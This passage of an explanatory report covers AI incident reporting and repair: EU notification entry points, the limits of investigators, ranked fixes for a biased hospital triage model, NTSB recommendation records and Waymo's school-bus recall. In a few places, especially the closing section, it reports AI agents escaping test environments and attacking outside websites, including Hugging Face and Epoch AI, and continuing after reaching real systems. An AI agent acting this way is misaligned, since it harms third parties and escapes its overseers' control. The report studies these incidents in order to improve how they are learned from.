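France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden opposed an EU-level portal in March. In the Council of the EU's *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (2026), they argue that it would add a layer to national systems that already work, even though most organisations operate in only one or a few countries. They also fear that storing reports from all 27 member states in one place would create a tempting target for hackers. They point out that a report is often a request for help. National response teams record the details and help the victim, and companies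 have learned to trust them.

The governments largely won that argument within the Council of the EU, which represents the member states. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that on 21 October 2026 the Council adopted a negotiating position that would replace the EU portal with one entry point in each country. ENISA would only run an information point. Under a draft from May, the Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a single national notification would reach every relevant authority in that country. The information point would tell companies which duties apply and where to report, but could not accept or store reports.

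None of this is law yet. White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks with the European Parliament can begin only once the Parliament has agreed its own position.

BSA, a trade association for software companies, complained in May that the Council's drafts favoured "fragmented and overlapping national reporting channels". A company whose AI system failed in six countries could still have to report through six entry points, although the May draft asks governments to make them work together.

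### Where the AI Act fits in

The Commission's proposal did not cover incident reports under the AI Act. In comments that the Council of the EU (2026) gathered from member states in March, the Luxembourg regulator ILR noted this and asked for the Act to be added. DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies, makes the same request in *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026) and also asks for a single template for all the laws.

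The May draft again left the AI Act out of its list of laws whose definitions, deadlines and forms the Commission should try to align. The draft's entry points would serve any EU law that provides for their use, so legislators could add the AI Act later. Neither The Brussels Times nor White mentions such an addition in the October position.

The entry point would therefore help the European hospital least with the AI part of the incident. The hospital could report the open server under NIS2 and the GDPR in one notification, but the developers' three reports would stay separate.

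Adding the AI Act to the portal would bring more of the reports together, but it would not determine who investigates. A portal sends each authority the information that the law entitles it to, and each authority keeps its own powers and its own reasons for asking questions. The six governments insisted that national authorities remain the sole recipients of reports and keep control of what happens to them. A law, or an agreement signed before the incident, would still have to establish who interviews the engineers first and who may copy the logs.

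A portal could at least speed up that decision if it showed each authority which others had received the report. The device authority would know on the first morning that a data protection authority was also involved, and could call it before either asked the developer to change anything.

Sending every authority the same text would have made it harder for Cruise to hide the dragging, because any recipient could have caught the omission. But if a company doesn't know about a cause, every authority would start without that information. A shared form would save the most effort and lose the least if at least one authority also collected evidence elsewhere, such as from the hospital's nurses or the victim's servers.

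## Which findings lead to lasting fixes?

Several inquiries can agree on the cause of an incident without anyone fixing that cause. Suppose a medicines regulator finds that a pharmacy chain's chatbot gave the wrong dose partly because its developer had trained the model to answer questions instead of asking them. If the regulator has no authority over the developer, it may only be able to write a letter. The developer might accept the finding but decide that retraining costs too much for one customer's problem. The pharmacy chain might promise that a pharmacist will check every leaflet, then stop within months because nobody follows up.

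### What investigators leave out

Investigators often anticipate these obstacles and adjust their advice. *What you find is not always what you fix* (2010), by Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, draws on interviews with 22 accident investigators in Sweden. Their fields included rail, shipping, nuclear power and patient safety, according to The Human Diver's *Stop Rules*. In principle, an investigator finds the causes and then recommends a fix for each. The interviewees believed they worked this way, but their descriptions suggested otherwise. Many ended the analysis at "preventable causes", those for which a practical remedy already existed.

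According to Hutchinson's summary of the study, some investigators stopped after tracing the causes three steps back from the event, and others stopped once they had about five fixes. Managers disliked criticism, which made it harder to examine their part in an accident. Investigators also had difficulty interviewing people outside their own company. Some recommended changes that the organisation was already considering, or a cheap remedy to use until a better one arrived. None of the investigators blamed poor methods, and Lundberg and colleagues doubt that better ones would remove most of these constraints.

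Much of this is sensible, since ignored recommendations help nobody. But if investigators leave out the causes they can't fix, people who later search the records won't learn about them. AI incident records could fill up with configuration errors, which engineers know how to repair, and contain little about why a model carried on after inferring that it had probably reached a real company's systems. Investigators could avoid this by listing causes with no known remedy separately from their recommendations.

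Interviews with 22 people in one country can show what kinds of constraint exist, but not how common they are. A related study, *Strategies for dealing with resistance to recommendations from accident investigations*, used 25 interviews with Swedish investigators and found that organisations also resist recommendations for reasons of ethics and power.

### Strong repairs and weak ones

Safety specialists rank fixes partly by how much they depend on people doing the right thing every time. In workplace safety, this ranking is called the hierarchy of controls. Removing the hazard comes first, then replacing it with something less dangerous, then barriers and automatic devices, then rules, warnings and training. The usual version ends with protective equipment, which has no obvious equivalent for software.

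In May 2025, a light rail vehicle in Norristown, Pennsylvania, failed to stop at the end of the line and hit the bumping post. According to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, the operator, SEPTA, then reminded staff to stay focused, put up larger stop signs, cut the approach speed from 15 mph to 5 mph, and installed devices that trigger the emergency brake when a train overshoots. These devices don't depend on the driver's attention, so they can still trigger the brake when a distracted driver misses the sign or forgets the reminder.

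The table applies the ranking to the hospital's triage system, which ranked patients from one ethnic group too low.

| Repair, strongest first | What the hospital or developer would do | How it could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the system | Nurses rank patients without it | Nurses may be slower, or have biases of their own |
| Retrain the model | The developer removes past waiting times from the training data | The model may learn the same bias from another clue |
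| Restrict its permissions | The system can move a patient up the queue but never below the nurse's own ranking | Busy nurses may stop making their own ranking |
| Add monitoring | An alarm sounds when somebody with chest pain has waited 20 minutes | Staff may get used to the alarm and ignore it |
| Instruct users | The hospital trains nurses to question low rankings | Nurses forget, or trust a system that is usually right |

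Ranking fixes by how directly they change the hazard is less reliable for AI than for machinery. Retraining ranks high, but it is hard to tell whether it has worked, whereas an engineer can test a limit on the model's permissions in an afternoon. When nobody fully understands a model, limiting its permissions may therefore be safer than retraining it, and a cautious hospital would want both.

Organisations often choose from the bottom of the list because those repairs are quick and cheap. The hospital in Peerally and colleagues' wrong-lens case did so, and the error happened again. Sidney Dekker's chapter *Abandoning the Fallacy of a Quick Fix* describes retraining the people involved, writing a procedure and "adding just a little bit more technology" as false quick fixes. The last of these is a warning against responding to each AI incident with another monitor.

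### Who can order a repair

An investigator's powers limit which of these repairs it can bring about.

| Investigator | What it can order | What it can only ask for |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Any change to its own system | Changes by its customers and suppliers |
| NHTSA, the US road safety regulator | Answers, documents, fines and recalls | A particular design for the repair, which the company normally chooses |
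| The EU's AI Office | Documents, fines and limits on offering a model in the EU | Changes to how a hospital or bank uses the model |
| A prosecutor | Nothing directly, but can bring charges and negotiate conditions, as with Cruise | Repairs outside such a deal |
| The NTSB | Evidence | Every repair |
| Outside researchers such as METR | Nothing | Evidence and every repair |

The developer has the most control over the model, but its investigators may still have to persuade their managers. A fine gives the company a reason to act but lets it choose the repair, so it might choose a cheap one from the bottom of the ranking.

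Regulators can also impose large penalties on companies that don't answer their questions. When NHTSA demanded information from the robotaxi company Waymo in December 2025, it warned that failing to answer could cost up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. In the letter, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked for the causal and contributing factors in every incident and for the company's own analyses, including drafts, which METR could have requested but not compelled.

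### How often the NTSB gets its way

The NTSB can only recommend, so its record gives some idea of what advice can achieve. It issued nearly 9,000 recommendations between 1967 and 1995, and recipients accepted and implemented more than 80% of them, according to Sweedler, a former NTSB executive cited in Roggow's *Exploring National Transportation Safety Board Aviation Modality Recommendations Through Content and Sentiment* (2025). An older AVweb article, *…And NTSB Struggles To Resolve Safety Issues*, gives the board's own success rate as almost 82% of more than 12,100 recommendations since 1967.

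The board itself decides what counts as a success. Its staff assess each recipient's response, and its members approve a classification. ISHN's *NTSB closes 8 safety recommendations* shows the main labels, which record whether the recipient did what the board asked, did something else the board found acceptable, or did more than it asked. They also cover recommendations closed after an unacceptable response and those replaced by newer ones.

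Success rates look better if they leave out the recommendations that are still open. In 2025 the board closed 113 recommendations as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable, a success rate of 90%. But at the end of that year, another 197 recommendations to federal transport agencies and the Coast Guard were still open with responses that the board considered unacceptable. NHTSA accounted for 62 of those, yet by this measure its success rate for 2025 would be 100%, with five recommendations closed as acceptable and none as unacceptable. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* page gives lower totals for the year, 67 acceptable and nine unacceptable, but a similar proportion.

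Journalists who counted differently found a worse record. Over 25 years, the board closed nearly a quarter of its recommendations to the aviation regulator as unacceptable or replaced them after a later crash, according to InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air*. *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026) describes an analysis that found the federal rail regulator had acted on only five of 81 recommendations. Six months after the board issued 50 recommendations following the Washington air collision, its chairwoman complained about slow progress on them (Homendy, 2026, *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*).

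Advice can still produce good fixes, though often slowly. In September 2022 a seaplane crashed near Mutiny Bay, Washington, killing all ten people aboard, because a small lock ring was missing from its controls. The manufacturer used to let mechanics judge whether an old ring was good enough to reuse, but on the National Transportation Safety Board's recommendation, it now tells them to fit a new one whenever they repair or dismantle the part. The board closed that recommendation in April 2026, more than three and a half years after the crash.

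Some organisations act before the final report. The NTSB counted 356 of these "safety actions" in 2025, including one that involved SEPTA's new brake devices.

None of these figures measure how many accidents the repairs prevented. A recommendation counts as adopted once the recipient has acted, even if the action doesn't work.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo found a cause and fixed it within about two months, but its cars kept passing school buses.

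In August 2025 Waymo released software that changed how its cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars then began to stop for a school bus but drive off while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses, and the new software sometimes classified a waiting car as blocking the bus. The car then moved on to get out of the way.

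Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, although the company recognised its significance only later. In October its engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. NHTSA opened its own inquiry on 17 October, and its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) cites media reports as the reason. By 17 November Waymo had repaired every affected car.

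The school district in Austin, Texas, had meanwhile documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop driving at times when children get on and off buses. On 24 November, NHTSA official Topka asked the company whether it had done so (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo declined to suspend service. It believed the new software already made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

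In December Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 cars. All of them had already been running the new software for three weeks, so the recall repaired nothing further. But it put Waymo's explanation on the public record, where others could compare it with what happened later.

By mid-January 2026 the district had counted 24 violations, some of them after the update, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. The NTSB was also investigating, and its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), reconstructs a violation from 12 January. The car stopped correctly, then sent a human assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was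 hurt. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

The recall report had described cars that wrongly decided to move by themselves. In this case the car waited until a person gave it the wrong answer, which is a different fault. Waymo could therefore have found the right cause in October and repaired it properly, and its cars could still have failed to stay put for some buses. In its letter of 3 December, NHTSA had already asked Waymo to explain the role of remote assistants and how the company designs the screens they use.

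The NTSB later added a violation from 25 March to its inquiry, according to Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026). The inquiry was still open in November. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

### Did the repair hold?

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the repair was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had received no citations since March. Citations depend on someone noticing a violation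 and issuing a ticket, and schools were closed for part of that time.

The repair didn't end the violations, but it may have made them rarer. NHTSA keeps the real totals confidential, but as an invented example, suppose 40 cars passed stopped school buses in the two months before Waymo completed the update, and 60 did in the next eight months of school. Most incidents would have come after the repair, even though the monthly number fell from 20 to 7.5. NHTSA may be able to calculate the rate of violations per encounter, since it asked Waymo how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus.

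| Body | What it learned | What it could do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | New software made cars think they were blocking the bus | Change the software, or stop driving at school times |
| Austin school district | Violations continued after the update | Issue $300 tickets and ask Waymo to stop |
| NHTSA | Most of the incidents it identified came after the update | Demand answers and a further recall |
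| NTSB | In at least one case, a remote assistant gave the wrong answer | Recommend changes |

The school district had the least power over Waymo's software, but it noticed within two months that the problem had continued. Its buses carry cameras that film any car passing a stop arm, so it didn't depend on Waymo's records. NHTSA asked questions throughout, but didn't open its formal inquiry into the repair until almost a year after the update.

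The district had also proposed the strongest repair, which was to keep Waymo's cars off the road during the hours when children board school buses. Neither faulty software nor an assistant's mistake could then have put those children at risk. Waymo would have lost some of its morning and afternoon business, and more human drivers could have ended up on the road. The episode still gives some support to a pause until someone outside the company has checked that a repair works.

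### Do lessons reach other companies?

Other robotaxi companies could learn from the Michigan assistant's mistake without having the same accident. In transport, the NTSB routinely spreads such lessons. After a gas explosion killed seven people at a sweet factory in Pennsylvania in 2023, it sent recommendations to the factory's owner and the gas company, and also to all 50 states and several industry associations.

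AI developers have no equivalent with the same reach. GovAI points out that even when a company reports an incident under the EU's rules, nothing requires developers to routinely share what they learned with the rest of the industry.

The clearest sign of learning between AI developers in 2026 is that Anthropic, around the time of the Hugging Face breach, searched its own test runs for similar escapes and then asked METR to investigate what it found. This suggests that one company's incident can lead another to look for the same problem, though the timing doesn't prove that OpenAI's incident prompted the search. Anthropic may have had other reasons, such as pressure from regulators. Searching old tests is also different from making a lasting change to how the company runs new ones.

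OpenAI's public explanation of a danger didn't prevent a fairly similar incident at another company. About two months after OpenAI reported that impossible tasks had contributed to its breach, Trajectory Labs set its own agents the impossible task that led them to attack Epoch AI's website. Trajectory's staff may not have read OpenAI's report, or may have thought their own safeguards were good enough.

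Government advice, such as the American agencies' October guidance on finding the root cause before restarting a system, might spread lessons more widely than a company's own report. But companies can ignore voluntary advice, and outsiders may struggle to tell which ones have.
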